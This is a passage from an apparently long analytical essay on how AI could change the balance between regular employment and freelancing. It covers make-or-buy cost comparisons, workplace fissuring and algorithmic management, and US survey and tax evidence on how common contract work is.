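The same devices also moved work out of firms. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) examined whether businesses shipped goods with their own fleets or outside carriers. Businesses used their own fleets more when the devices improved monitoring, but used outside carriers more when the devices showed a truck's location and let dispatchers message the driver. Outside carriers are better at finding a load for the return trip. Baker and Hubbard leave open whether these results apply outside trucking.

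Some jobs are still protected because their value is hard to measure. The benefits of training junior staff or keeping software easy to repair appear late or in somebody else's results, so a client who writes a review on the day a project ends can't judge them yet.

### A steady income

A regular wage also works as insurance. A freelance designer might be equally likely to earn $90,000 or $40,000 in any year, for an average of $65,000. If a given percentage change in income matters equally to her at every level, she would value that uncertain income the same as a certain $60,000. A firm with hundreds of staff could pay her $62,000 every year. She would be better off, and if her work still brought in $65,000 on average, the firm would gain an average of $3,000 a year.

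People can't normally buy insurance against a fall in their wages. Holmstrom argues in *Contractual Models of the Labor Market* that firms and workers can therefore both gain from long-term contracts, and that as they make these contracts, a market where wages rise and fall like auction prices collapses.

The economist Frank Knight argued that hardly anyone would guarantee the result of another person's work without the power to direct it. Coase replied that clients routinely promise a contractor a fixed sum for a job without directing the work. Insurance may therefore explain why employees get steady pay better than it explains why they have bosses. A guild like the one Malone and Laubacher proposed could provide some of that insurance, and a freelancer with ten clients already spreads her risk.

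Those substitutes work less well for people without savings or people whose clients all cut back in the same recession. Regular employment, though, is poor protection against automation. An employer can keep paying a designer through a slow month, but it will probably let her go if demand for her occupation falls permanently.

### Cheaper markets and cheaper management

Coase noted that most inventions change both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of using the market. In his example, the telephone would make firms smaller only if it reduced the cost of using the market by more than it reduced the cost of organising work internally. The same is true of AI. An agent that can brief a freelancer can also brief an employee, and software that searches a marketplace for a rare skill can also search the staff directory.

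Under the make-or-buy rule, a firm will replace an employee with a freelancer only if transaction costs fall more than organising costs, by a margin greater than employment's original cost advantage. In the kitchen appliance maker's case, an AI agent did most of the hiring and checking, which made a freelancer $260 cheaper per manual than the firm's own technical writer. If AI also cut organising costs by more than $260 per manual, the firm would keep its writer.

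That saving could most obviously come from her 600 idle hours a year. If AI helped her spend 300 of them on sales brochures that the firm needed anyway, organising costs would fall by $400 a manual. Her total cost would then be $2,200, compared with $2,340 for the freelancer.

The answer changes again if AI also cuts the time for each manual to 10 hours. With the agent's help, a freelancer would then cost the firm $765 a manual. The employee would have 1,500 idle hours a year, and the firm would need to find useful work for nearly 1,400 of them to justify keeping her. AI could therefore save her job or end it, depending on these numbers.

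*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes an extreme possibility. If AI makes it cheap for one organisation to maintain many different capabilities, an economy of specialised firms could change abruptly into one with a few large firms operating in many industries. But if AI agents do most of the work inside those firms, regular jobs could disappear along with freelance ones.

Comparing costs in this way can also leave out who answers for the work. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that when a firm uses something AI helped to produce, someone may have to evaluate, defend and stand behind it. If a freelancer's AI tool drafts safety instructions and a customer gets hurt, the manufacturer will want somebody who can explain why they were written that way. This is a reason to keep a responsible person on staff where mistakes are expensive, though not a decisive one, because firms have long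 relied on outside lawyers and accountants for work of this kind.

### Employees who take on specialist tasks

People already use AI for work outside their own occupation. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study for OpenAI, sampled more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from American users in eight groups of occupations, including design, engineering, marketing and law. A model matched each message to an activity in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Chin and Richmond then sorted the messages by whether the activity belonged to the sender's occupation, to a different occupation, or to most occupations, as writing emails does.

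Of the messages, 61.5 per cent were classed as generic, 21.8 per cent as part of the sender's own occupation and 16.8 per cent as part of another occupation. Among the messages that were not generic, 43.5 per cent were part of another occupation. That share reached 77 per cent for customer experience workers and 75 per cent for designers.

OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the example of a marketer who troubleshoots a website without waiting for a developer. If the firm would otherwise have hired a freelance developer through a marketplace, the marketplace loses a project. The firm saves the freelancer's fee and the cost of hiring, and it has more reason to keep the marketer.

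Raith's model suggests how AI could strengthen regular employment. A firm may not have enough work for a database specialist or a website specialist, but it may have enough for one person who does both at different times. Raith writes that firms pay a regular wage "only to people who always have something to do". AI can widen the range of tasks one employee can do.

Employees may take over a freelancer's advertising copy sooner than her design work. Marketing tasks made up 8.9 per cent of messages from people in other fields and engineering tasks 7.4 per cent, but design tasks only 1.7 per cent. Among users with a typical volume of messages, tasks from outside their own occupation were also slightly more common in small workspaces, at 18.9 per cent in those with two to five seats and 16.3 per cent in those with more than a hundred. Small firms have fewer specialists to ask, so some of these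 tasks might otherwise have gone to freelancers. The pattern was not consistent among the heaviest users, though, and the number of seats in a workspace is not the same as the size of the firm.

Chin and Richmond counted messages, not hours or finished projects. They did not measure whether firms bought less outside work or estimate effects on employment, and their sample does not represent the whole American workforce. They don't know whether anyone used the output, how good it was or whether a specialist checked it. They also don't know what the sender would have done without AI, who might have hired a freelancer, asked a colleague, struggled through the task alone or left it undone. Freelancers can also use the same tools to offer clients more, as when a designer can now write the copy as well.

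There is better evidence that employers are changing what jobs involve. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million American job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. It used a language model to estimate each posting's AI exposure, meaning the share of its tasks that current AI could do or greatly speed up. Average exposure declined through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring towards less exposed kinds of job accounted for 52 per cent of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5 per cent. Many employers therefore kept advertising a job but changed its tasks. However, job postings don't show whether a task that disappeared from an advertisement went to software, a colleague or a freelancer.

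## The cases that marketplaces will shrink, or grow at workers' expense

Freelance marketplaces work best for projects that a client can describe to a stranger. A client who has written a clear brief and can judge the result on a screen, as in the website example, has already done much of the work needed to give the job to an AI model.

Sarah O'Connor (2026) of the Financial Times argues in *Automation is coming for the gig economy* that automation threatens gig work, which both its champions and its critics had called the future of work. Platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork split jobs into remote tasks that need little knowledge of the client's organisation and few personal relationships, which made those tasks unusually easy to automate.

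### Why freelance projects could go first

The make-or-buy rule compares an employee with a freelancer, but a firm can now also use AI. It saves money by using AI instead of a freelancer when

AI fees + cost of instructing and checking < freelancer's price + transaction costs.

Suppose an online shop pays a freelancer $300 for a batch of product descriptions. A manager whose time costs $60 an hour spends an hour writing the brief, an hour choosing the freelancer and agreeing on terms, and half an hour checking the result, so the batch costs $450 in total. If an AI model writes the descriptions for $5, and the manager spends an hour on the brief and an hour and a half checking and correcting the result, the same batch costs $155.

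Even if better tools eliminated the time spent hiring the freelancer and checking her work, her $300 price would still be nearly twice the cost of using AI. That is a serious problem for the forecast that cheap contracting will move work to freelancers, at least for projects that AI does well. The freelancer keeps the work if the AI's mistakes are hard to find and fix. In this example, she becomes the cheaper choice once checking and correcting the AI's output takes six and a half hours.

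Employees do many of the same tasks as freelancers, but their jobs usually include other tasks too. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI also depends on how costly it is to split a job up. Suppose a staff designer spends 30 per cent of her week on banner advertisements. If AI takes those over, her employer still needs her for the other 70 per cent, and may well find her something else to do. A freelancer hired only for banners loses all her work from that firm. The staff designer has less protection in a large department, because a firm with ten designers like her could do the remaining work with seven.

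Freelancers are also easier to let go than employees. *AI's first substitution*, an article by the lead economist of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, points out that a client owes a freelancer no severance pay and needs no HR process. The client can let a contract expire and not post another.

A similar case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that bought its customer service from outside suppliers. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024), its CEO said that after launching a chatbot, the company needed a little more than 2,000 agents on average instead of 3,000, and that it laid off none of its own employees as a result. The agents may have had regular jobs with the suppliers, so this is evidence about how easily a client can stop buying services, not about freelancers in particular. Klarna had also stopped recruiting and was letting its own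 staff shrink as people left, so AI can reduce regular employment too, but it may take longer.

Official figures could miss much of the damage to freelancers. O'Connor explains that freelancers have no employer to dismiss them, so the loss appears as fewer tasks and lower income.

### Freelancing as an early warning

If freelancers lose work first because clients can drop them quickly, employees who do similar tasks might be next. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, calls freelancers the "leading edge" of a change that will also reach salaried staff. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* gives a related reason for studying Upwork: employment contracts adjust slowly and cover a mix of tasks, so AI's early effects may not show up in ordinary employment statistics. Freelancers start and finish projects all the time, so a fall in demand shows up within months.

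This reasoning assumes that the main difference between freelancers and employees is how fast firms can adjust. If employees also do things that are hard to separate from their exposed tasks, freelancers could lose a lot of work without many employees losing theirs. The Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, in a summary of Garicano's work, uses the example of radiologists, who talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases as well as reading scans. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but radiology is now among the best-paid medical specialties and is hiring at record levels.

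*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that online freelance markets are a small part of the labour market and mostly consist of short individual contracts, so they provide little evidence about how teams or whole firms reorganise their work. The Brookings article notes a similar limit on its own findings.

Data from Ramp's customers fit the idea that freelancers and employees can fare differently. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) found that more than half of the firms that used freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. However, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that the firms that spent most on AI per employee had about 10 per cent more staff over the two years after adopting it than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Firms that spent less on AI saw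 no clear change.

AI may not have caused that growth. The adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing. The researchers compared them with firms that adopted AI later, but a firm may buy a lot of AI when it expects to expand. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every firm that stops using freelancers will soon lay off its employees.

### If cheaper projects mean more projects

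AI could also increase the demand for freelancers by making their work cheaper. Suppose a freelancer charges $50 an hour and needs 40 hours to make a company video. If AI cuts that to 20 hours, the price falls from $2,000 to $1,000. Freelancers as a group will work as many hours as before if clients buy twice as many videos, and more if clients buy three times as many. At a fixed hourly rate, total hours rise only if purchases grow by a larger factor than the price falls. Economists call how strongly purchases respond to price the elasticity of demand.

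That growth is most plausible for projects that many clients want but can't yet afford. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they become, but it might want a video for each of its products. Even then, clients may use AI to make the videos themselves.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes a shift towards larger, more complicated projects. It cites earlier Upwork research which found that simple tasks done with AI became more common but less lucrative, while demand grew for complex services, including supervising and correcting AI output. Upwork has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but there is some independent support for it. Research by Raj, Yiu and Seamans, summarised by Knowledge at Wharton, found that total contracts and earnings on one large platform held steady after ChatGPT launched, even as freelancers moved between kinds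 of work.

Freelancers may save time on unpaid work too. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (2026) includes a model in which doing unpaid tasks faster partly makes up for lower income from paid ones. But the freelancers it surveyed in Nairobi reported growing competition, and if everyone can apply for more projects in the same time, some of the benefit will disappear.

Rajpal doubts that correcting AI output offers lasting security, and he cites translation as a precedent. As machine translation improved, many translators moved from writing translations to correcting the machine's drafts. Clients paid less for this work, even though fluent mistakes can be harder to find than obvious ones. He expects freelance writers and programmers to follow the same path. They would practise their original skill less, and they would lose the correction work too once AI agents could check their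 own output. His article is a position paper that draws partly on unfinished interviews, so its account of the present is better supported than its forecast.

### Moving costs onto workers

A marketplace could also grow because it lets firms avoid the costs of employment. David Weil, who ran the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division from 2014 to 2017, made a broader version of this argument in *The Fissured Workplace* (2014). He uses "fissuring" to mean splitting off work that a company once managed itself.

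In testimony to the US Congress, *Preparing for the Future of Work Through Understanding the Present of Work*, Weil (2019) traced outsourcing to pressure from investors. Companies concentrated on the activities that earned them the most and contracted out the rest. They often began with payroll and accounting, then moved to cleaning and security, and in some cases to work that had seemed central, such as hotel housekeeping or basic legal research in law firms. The contractors often hired subcontractors of their own.

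Every business in a chain of subcontractors needs a profit, so margins shrink towards the bottom. Wages are one of the few costs that the businesses at the bottom can control, which gives them a reason to underpay workers or neglect their safety. In the mid-2000s, AT&T and Verizon relied on layers of subcontractors to expand their mobile networks quickly. The death rate among workers on the towers was three times that of underground coal miners.

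Weil and Goldman observe in *Labor Standards, the Fissured Workplace, and the On-Demand Economy* that directly employed workers cost a business more than contracted ones, in work ranging from landscaping to software coding. But a lower cost to the business doesn't always mean a lower total cost. Suppose an employee earns $30 an hour and her employer pays another $10 for insurance, pension contributions and payroll taxes. The firm replaces her job with a contract at $34 an hour and spends $2 an hour managing it. The same benefits and taxes cost her $12 an hour when she pays for them alone.

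| Per hour | Employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | $40 | $36 |
| What the worker has left | $30 | $22 |

The firm gains $4 and the worker loses $8, so together they are $4 worse off. If she could insist on $42 an hour, which would leave her with $30 as before, the firm would pay $44 in total and would prefer to keep her as an employee. The argument therefore depends on workers having too little bargaining power to charge for the costs they take on. A cleaner with few alternatives is more likely to be in that position than a database specialist with a waiting list.

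Weil calls many app-based businesses "digital fissured workplaces". Uber, for example, sets the price and standard of service, and uses software to reward, discourage and monitor drivers much as a manager would. Weil and Goldman (2020), in *Who's Responsible Here?*, argue that such companies treat workers like employees but classify them as contractors. Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026) makes the same complaint about companies that let algorithms set pay, assign tasks and decide who may keep working.

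The complaint about control fits a designer on Upwork less well than a driver, but the argument about cost applies to both. Weil also mentions copy-editing, illustration and marketing in publishing, where much of the work could go to the kinds of people who sell on skill marketplaces.

Firms can shift costs in this way without adding to the number of freelancers. Weil estimated that 23 million people, nearly 19 per cent of American private-sector workers, were in highly fissured industries in 2017. Many had regular jobs with a subcontractor or a franchise, so surveys of independent contractors would not count them. He considered the estimate conservative because it left out many industries where the practice was only partial. But it included everyone in the industries it covered, even those who worked directly for the main company.

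### Pushed into freelancing, or better off there

People may also turn to contract work because they have lost a job or can't find one. UNDP's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025) warns that workers whom AI displaces from formal jobs may have to move into informal work. Something similar may already have happened in China during a long construction slump and growing factory automation. O'Connor cites estimates that the number of drivers and couriers there rose by 10 million in two years, to 53 million by 2025. The number of gig workers could therefore rise because regular jobs are scarce, even if nobody prefers gig work and firms have found no better way to organise.

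There are some signs of this kind of work among professionals. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) describes gig-style terms spreading to doctors and lawyers. *AI Is Contributing to the Gigification of Work* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, describes a new class of gig workers who repair faulty AI-written code. After cutting its use of outsourced agents, Klarna tried a customer service scheme in which people work remotely and choose their own hours. Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* reports that a spokesperson called it "a small test". These examples show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

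Contracting out can also make work better or cheaper without hurting anyone. A payroll specialist who serves fifty small companies learns a new tax rule once, whereas fifty office managers would each have to learn it. Workers can also gain. In *Automation could create a more inclusive economy through high skilled side work*, Ferenstein argued that part-time gigs let people gain experience in a new occupation before they leave their old one. He thought this would need a new safety net that gave people time for side work during a normal 40-hour week.

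Comparing the same work before and after a firm contracts it out can help distinguish specialisation from cost-shifting. If the work takes fewer hours or its quality improves, specialisation is probably part of the reason. If the same people do the same work in the same way for less, the firm has mostly moved costs onto them. Weil cites research in which earnings fell even when the work and workers were identical. This supports his argument for the occupations studied, but it is weaker evidence about a programmer who leaves a job voluntarily and finds five clients.

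Some people also prefer gig work despite its faults. *Gigification* (Wray, 2025) quotes a London food courier who says gig work offers "zero rights and zero protection" but doubts he could ever work for someone again.

### Gig conditions inside regular jobs

Ride-hailing companies had to manage thousands of drivers without supervisors, so they used software to do it. An employer can use the same methods on its own staff. For example, at a company where 40 employees answer customers' questions by phone and email, software can record every call and message as a separate task with a start, a finish and a customer rating. It can then send each new task to whoever is free, compare everyone's speed and ratings, and predict how many people the company will need each hour.

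The company can now use those results to decide who gets the best shifts, who gets a bonus and who loses their job. If contracts allow variable hours, it can also schedule people only for the busy parts of the day. An employee who used to be paid for quiet afternoons would then go home early and lose that pay. She would bear some of the cost of slow periods, as a freelancer does, but official statistics would still count her as an employee.

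AI could extend this kind of management to work that has been too varied to monitor closely, because a language model can read every email or summarise every meeting. In a Guardian opinion article, *Forget the AI job apocalypse*, Islam (2026) sees a growing divide between people who use AI to extend their skills and people whose working lives depend on opaque systems of surveillance and control.

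Employers have reasons to limit such monitoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff whose pay depends on a score will neglect whatever the score leaves out, such as helping a new colleague. Employees also keep legal protections that contractors lack. But once a company has turned a job into recorded, measurable tasks, it can more easily contract out or automate the work, so employees could eventually lose their jobs as well as their quiet time at work.

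### Questions that separate the four forecasts

The four forecasts differ on these points of fact:

- Is the share of people who freelance for a living rising?
- Do people choose freelancing, or do they turn to it because they can't find a good job?
- After expenses, taxes and unpaid hours, do freelancers earn as much as employees who do the same work?
- How much security do freelancers have, and could the law give them more without removing clients' reasons to hire them?
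- Does AI reduce demand for freelancers more than demand for employees who do similar tasks?
- When a client stops buying from a marketplace, does the work go to software, to an employee or to a freelancer whom the client now pays directly?
- Does AI lower the cost of hiring outsiders by more than it lowers the cost of managing staff?
- Can clients still recognise a good freelancer when everyone can use AI to write a good proposal?
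- Does AI create enough new freelance projects to replace the ones it removes, and can the people who lost the old work do the new work?

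## How common freelancing is and what moves people into it

Recent estimates of freelancing in the United States range from about one in fourteen workers to more than a third of skilled office workers. The estimates cover different groups, but much of the gap comes from differences in the questions, who was asked and the period covered.

### Why the counts disagree

A salaried accountant who earned $800 in 2023 designing menus for a local restaurant could be counted as an employee or a freelancer, depending on the source. A government survey that asked about her main job in the past week would count her as an employee. If it also asked about second jobs, it would count her as a freelancer only if she had designed a menu that week. Tax records for 2023 would show her as a contractor, because firms had to report payments of $600 or more to a contractor that year. A survey that asked about any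 freelance work in the past twelve months would also count her as a freelancer.

Counting any platform work over a longer period, not just recent main jobs, can nearly triple the total. In *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, Atkins, Brummet and Johnson (2026) estimate that 1.6 per cent of American adults did platform work as their main job in the past week, while 4.4 per cent did at least some in the past six months.

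The highest totals come from private surveys that include occasional work. The Gig Economy Data Hub's *How many gig workers are there* puts the number of Americans who do some form of gig work at 42 million or more as of 2025, but only 10.2 per cent of workers rely on it for their main income. That percentage equals the government's July 2023 total for independent contractors, on-call workers, temporary agency staff and people whom contract firms supply to clients, and many people in these groups are employees. When the economists Anat Bracha and Mary Burke included informal side work, they found that a third of adults did some, according to Brookings' *Independent workers and the modern labor market*.

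People also misunderstand the survey questions. In 2017 US government interviewers asked whether people had done any work in the past week through a website or app that finds customers and handles the payment. About 3 per cent of workers said yes. Statisticians then compared the answers with what people had said about their duties and employers, and judged 69 per cent of the yes answers wrong. The economists Katz and Krueger (2019) report in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* that the corrected share was about 1 per cent of workers. Among public administration workers who had said yes, 95 per cent turned out not to do such work.

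Other people forget to mention their small jobs. Katz and Krueger surveyed 2,291 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 39 per cent said they had held more than one job in the previous week. They then asked everyone about gigs or small paid tasks they had left out, and the share rose to 77 per cent. Katz and Krueger had sought out people with several jobs, so neither number applies to the wider workforce. But the experiment is good evidence that a standard question about second jobs can miss a lot of freelancing.

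### The government survey since 2005

The US government survey is the best record of people who freelance for a living, because it has used broadly the same questions since 1995 and covers about 60,000 households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, independent contractors were 7.4 per cent of workers in 2005, 6.9 per cent in 2017 and 7.4 per cent in July 2023.

That last figure represents 11.9 million people. Another 1.9 million worked as independent contractors in a second job, and including them would raise the share to at most 8.6 per cent. The survey probably misses some side work, for the reasons Katz and Krueger found, but people are much less likely to forget to report their main job.

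The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 28.1 per cent of workers in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media were independent contractors, the highest rate of any occupational group. Freelancing was already a normal way to earn a living in some skilled fields before generative AI could have had much effect.

The July 2023 survey took place only about eight months after ChatGPT's release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran it again in May 2025 and planned another round for July 2026, according to its *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026), but its *Supporting Statement for Contingent Work Supplement to the Current Population Survey*, prepared for the 2026 round, mentions published findings only from July 2023.

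The 2026 questionnaire should give a better count of platform work. It asks about the previous four weeks instead of one, and includes people who had no job at the time of the interview. It also asks how many days and hours people did platform work and what kind of work it was, which could help distinguish designers from drivers.

Even if the next figures show a rise in independent contracting, automation may not be the cause, because an ageing workforce could also raise the rate. Among workers aged 55 and over, 11.5 per cent were independent contractors in 2023, compared with 6.9 per cent of those aged 25 to 54. If five in every hundred workers moved from the younger group to the older one and each group's rate stayed the same, the national share would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. ADP Research (2025), part of a payroll company, expects demographic change to make self-employment an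 important part of job growth. It also reports that the self-employment rate has fallen gradually for two decades, to 5.7 per cent in 2023. The self-employment and contractor rates can move in different directions, partly because self-employed people include shopkeepers and other owners who employ staff.

### The rise that Katz and Krueger revised

The government did not run its survey between 2005 and 2017, so Katz and Krueger ran a similar one in late 2015. They surveyed 2,194 workers through an online panel belonging to the research institute RAND. *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (Katz and Krueger, 2019) reports that the share of workers in "alternative" arrangements rose from 10.7 per cent in 2005 to possibly as high as 15.8 per cent in 2015. These arrangements are independent contracting, on-call work, temporary agency work and work for contract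 firms.

A five-point rise in ten years would have been strong evidence that regular jobs were giving way to something else. But when the government's survey resumed in 2017, it showed a slight fall. Using their own definitions, Katz and Krueger calculated a share of 10.5 per cent from the government's 2017 data, which was 5.3 points below their 2015 result. They were able to explain 4.2 points of the gap:

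- **Too many people with several jobs (2.1 points).** About 13 per cent of the RAND sample had more than one job, compared with 5 per cent in the government's monthly survey, and such people may be more likely to do alternative work.
- **Answers on behalf of others (1.5 points).** In the government survey, about half the answers come from another member of the household, and these answers mention alternative work less often. In the RAND survey, everyone answered for themselves.
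- **A weaker economy (0.6 points).** Unemployment was higher in late 2015 than in May 2017, and alternative work is more common when unemployment is high.

After these adjustments, Katz and Krueger put the rise between 2005 and 2015 at 1 to 2 percentage points. They also estimated from the government surveys that the share of independent contractors alone was growing by 0.04 to 0.08 points a year, after allowing for unemployment. At that pace, the share would take 12 to 25 years to rise by one point.

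The second adjustment may mean that the government's figures are too low, since a husband, for example, may not know that his wife's work for a publisher is freelance. But freelancers who work at home may be more likely to answer the door, and the figures could then be right. Among people who answered for themselves, the share in alternative work was 11.8 per cent in both 2005 and 2017, so the whole decline between those years came from answers about somebody else.

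### Why tax records showed more self-employment

Between 2000 and 2016, self-employment in the United States rose according to tax records but fell according to surveys. Katz and Krueger found that the number of people filing Schedule C, the form on which sole traders report business income, rose from 12.9 to 16.6 per cent of total employment. The share of workers who told interviewers they were self-employed in an unincorporated business fell from 7.5 to 6.3 per cent.

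Side income explains part of the difference between tax records and surveys, which some people took as a sign of a boom in gig work that surveys had missed. The survey measure covers only main jobs, so it leaves side income out. Tax credits explain a lot of the rest. In the United States, low-income parents can get a credit that grows with their earnings up to a certain level. Suppose the credit adds 34 cents for each extra dollar a mother reports, and self-employment tax takes 15 cents. Reporting $1,000 from babysitting then leaves her $190 better off than not reporting it.

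*New gig work or changes in reporting?* (Garin, Jackson and Koustas, 2022) measured this effect by comparing parents whose first child was born just before the end of a year with those whose first child was born just after. Parents can qualify for that year's credit with a child born on 30 December, but not with one born on 2 January. By then, both groups have already done their work for the year. Yet those who qualified were much more likely to report self-employment income when doing so would increase their credit. The payments that firms reported making to them showed no such difference, and there was none among parents who had nothing to gain.

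The three economists conclude that changes in reporting could account for as much as 59 per cent of the growth in self-employment rates in tax data. They also attribute those rates' tendency to rise in recessions entirely to reporting. A rise in the number of people declaring business income is therefore weak evidence that more people are freelancing. The same caution may apply to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Steady Rise of the Nonemployer Business* (2025), which shows the number of businesses without employees rising every year from 1997 to 2023 except 2008.

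Payments reported by firms are more reliable because the worker doesn't decide whether to declare them. Collins, Garin and colleagues (2019), in *Is Gig Work Replacing Traditional Employment?*, found that the share of the workforce with such contract income grew by 1.9 percentage points from 2000 to 2016. More than half of the growth came after 2013, and almost all of that came from online labour platforms. For most people, the platform money supplemented other income.

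### Contract work from 2018 to 2023

Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026) give the most complete recent count in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*. They used the forms on which American firms and platforms report payments to contractors, and identified platform workers from the forms filed by more than 90 labour platforms. Their count leaves out a freelancer who works only for households, such as a piano teacher, because households don't file these forms.

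One of two large gaps in the records began in 2017, when some large platforms stopped sending forms about workers who received less than $20,000. Nearly a million platform workers a year disappeared from the data. Massachusetts and Vermont required forms from $600 upwards, so Garin and colleagues measured how platform work grew in those two states and assumed it grew at the same rate elsewhere. They had the state data to do this only for 2017 and 2018.

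The other gap arose because the pandemic prevented the tax authority from processing all the paper forms for 2019. The electronic forms were complete, and the ratio of all forms to electronic ones had followed a linear trend from 2014 to 2018. Garin and colleagues extended that trend to 2019 and estimated that the true number of contractor forms was about 1.3 times the recorded number. This gap hardly affects the figures for platform work, since platforms file electronically.

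In 2018, 10.8 per cent of the workforce had contract income on these forms, or 11.2 per cent after adding the missing platform workers. The share fell to 10.4 per cent in 2020 and reached 11.3 per cent in 2023, which is 0.5 points above the uncorrected 2018 figure and 0.1 points above the corrected one. The 2023 figure is uncorrected, so the true rise could be larger than 0.1 points, but neither increase suggests a rapid move out of regular jobs.

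The kind of contract work changed much more than the total. The number of platform workers roughly tripled, from fewer than 2 million in 2019 to about 5.6 million in 2023. (The paper also gives 5.8 million for 2023, but its detailed table adds up to 5.56 million.) Platforms added roughly 3.1 million workers in 2020 and 2021, and about 2.8 million of them received payments from a transport or delivery company. Creator platforms, which pay people for posting content, added about 150,000 workers in 2020. All other platforms, including those for tutoring, online medical care and professional services, remained a small part of the total.

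Some of the tripling may not be real growth. Ride-hailing companies mostly used the form with the $20,000 threshold, while delivery companies mostly reported anyone who earned at least $600. A driver who earned $9,000 from ride-hailing in 2019 might be missing from that year's data and appear in 2020 after switching to food delivery. Garin and colleagues can't tell how many did this. If all of the million or so missing workers switched, the number of platform workers roughly doubled instead of tripling.

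Other contract work declined. This table, which covers only contractors who filed Schedule C, shows some of the groups most relevant to skilled freelancing.

| Contractors who filed Schedule C | 2018 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform workers | 955,000 | 2,975,000 | +212% |
| All other contractors | 13,679,000 | 12,100,000 | −11.5% |
| Professional services | 1,858,000 | 1,757,000 | −5.5% |
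| Information | 177,000 | 162,000 | −8.9% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 806,000 | 779,000 | −3.4% |
| All other contractors with profits of $15,000 or more | 4,937,000 | 4,866,000 | −1.4% |
| Professional services, profits of $15,000 or more | 744,000 | 756,000 | +1.7% |

Most of the people who disappeared from contract work had been earning little from it. The number with profits below $15,000 fell by 17 per cent, while the number above that line hardly changed. Inflation probably raised the higher count a little by pushing some people over the fixed dollar line. Even so, the number of professional service contractors with substantial profits grew by less than 2 per cent in five years. If marketplaces were drawing skilled people out of jobs in large numbers before 2023, this group should have grown faster.

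According to the paper's detailed table, about 70 per cent of platform workers in 2023 also received wages from an employer that year, though not necessarily in the same months. Among all contractors, the share who were mainly self-employed fell from 45 per cent in 2018 to 40 per cent in 2023, so the share of the workforce who made their living mainly from contract work fell from about 5 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

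The government survey, in contrast, showed the share of independent contractors rising by half a percentage point between 2017 and 2023. Both results could be correct, because the survey includes people who sell to households. Garin and colleagues found a substantial increase in people who reported self-employment income but had no tax form from a firm or platform. They suggest this could be real growth in work for consumers, or another effect of tax credits, which were temporarily more generous in 2021.

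There is less evidence about the years since 2023, and much of it concerns drivers and couriers. ADP Research reported that American gig employment was 1.2 per cent lower in September 2025 than a year earlier. But Apptopia's *America's Gig Workforce Is Growing* (2026) found that daily use of six large apps for drivers, couriers and shoppers was 19 per cent higher in the second quarter of 2026, with data up to mid-May, than a year earlier. App use can rise even if the number of workers doesn't, because people may work more days or switch between apps, and Apptopia notes that some people use several.

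### Upwork's survey of skilled workers

Upwork's Future Workforce Index (2026) reports a much faster change. The share of skilled American knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28 to 38 per cent in a year. The share of full-time employees who said they were considering freelancing rose from 36 to 58 per cent.

Upwork surveyed 2,400 people in March and April 2026. It counted them as skilled if they worked above the administrative level in a skilled part of an organisation and earned more than a minimum it set using government salary data. This excludes drivers, cleaners and most builders, so one would expect a higher rate than the government's 7.4 per cent. Upwork's announcement does not specify how much freelance work a person had to do to count as a freelancer, or whether it had to be their main job.

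A ten-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone when the margin of error is 2 per cent, but that margin covers only chance differences in who is sampled. It doesn't cover a sample that includes too many people with side jobs, which was the largest single error in Katz and Krueger's 2015 result. They were experienced labour economists trying to copy a government survey, and their sample still produced most of a five-point rise that hadn't happened.

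Upwork sells access to skilled freelancers, so it also benefits when businesses believe that skilled people are leaving employment. The survey could still be right. It covers a period for which no government results are available, and AI may have changed people's behaviour since 2023. A sudden increase in side projects is also quite plausible if AI lets an employee finish one in an evening. But on its own, the survey is weak evidence that skilled people are replacing their jobs with freelance work.

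If many of Upwork's new freelancers have given up their jobs, the government's 2025 and 2026 surveys should show the share of independent contractors rising clearly above 7.4 per cent, especially in design, computing and business occupations. If most have added side projects instead, the surveys should show more people with second jobs.

### Freelancing in Europe

European figures show a longer, gradual rise in self-employment. Almost 23 million people in the European Union were solo self-employed in 2019, meaning they worked for themselves and had no employees. That was 15 per cent more than in 2002 and about 10 per cent of all employment. The equivalent share in the United States was just under 4 per cent.

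Self-employment in the European Union also became more skilled. The share of self-employed people who were managers, professionals or technicians rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 42 per cent in 2019. Solo self-employment includes many farmers, shopkeepers and tradespeople, so these figures don't measure how many people sell skills by the project. But they show that, even without recent AI, a rich economy can have far more people working alone than the United States does.

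### Choosing freelance work

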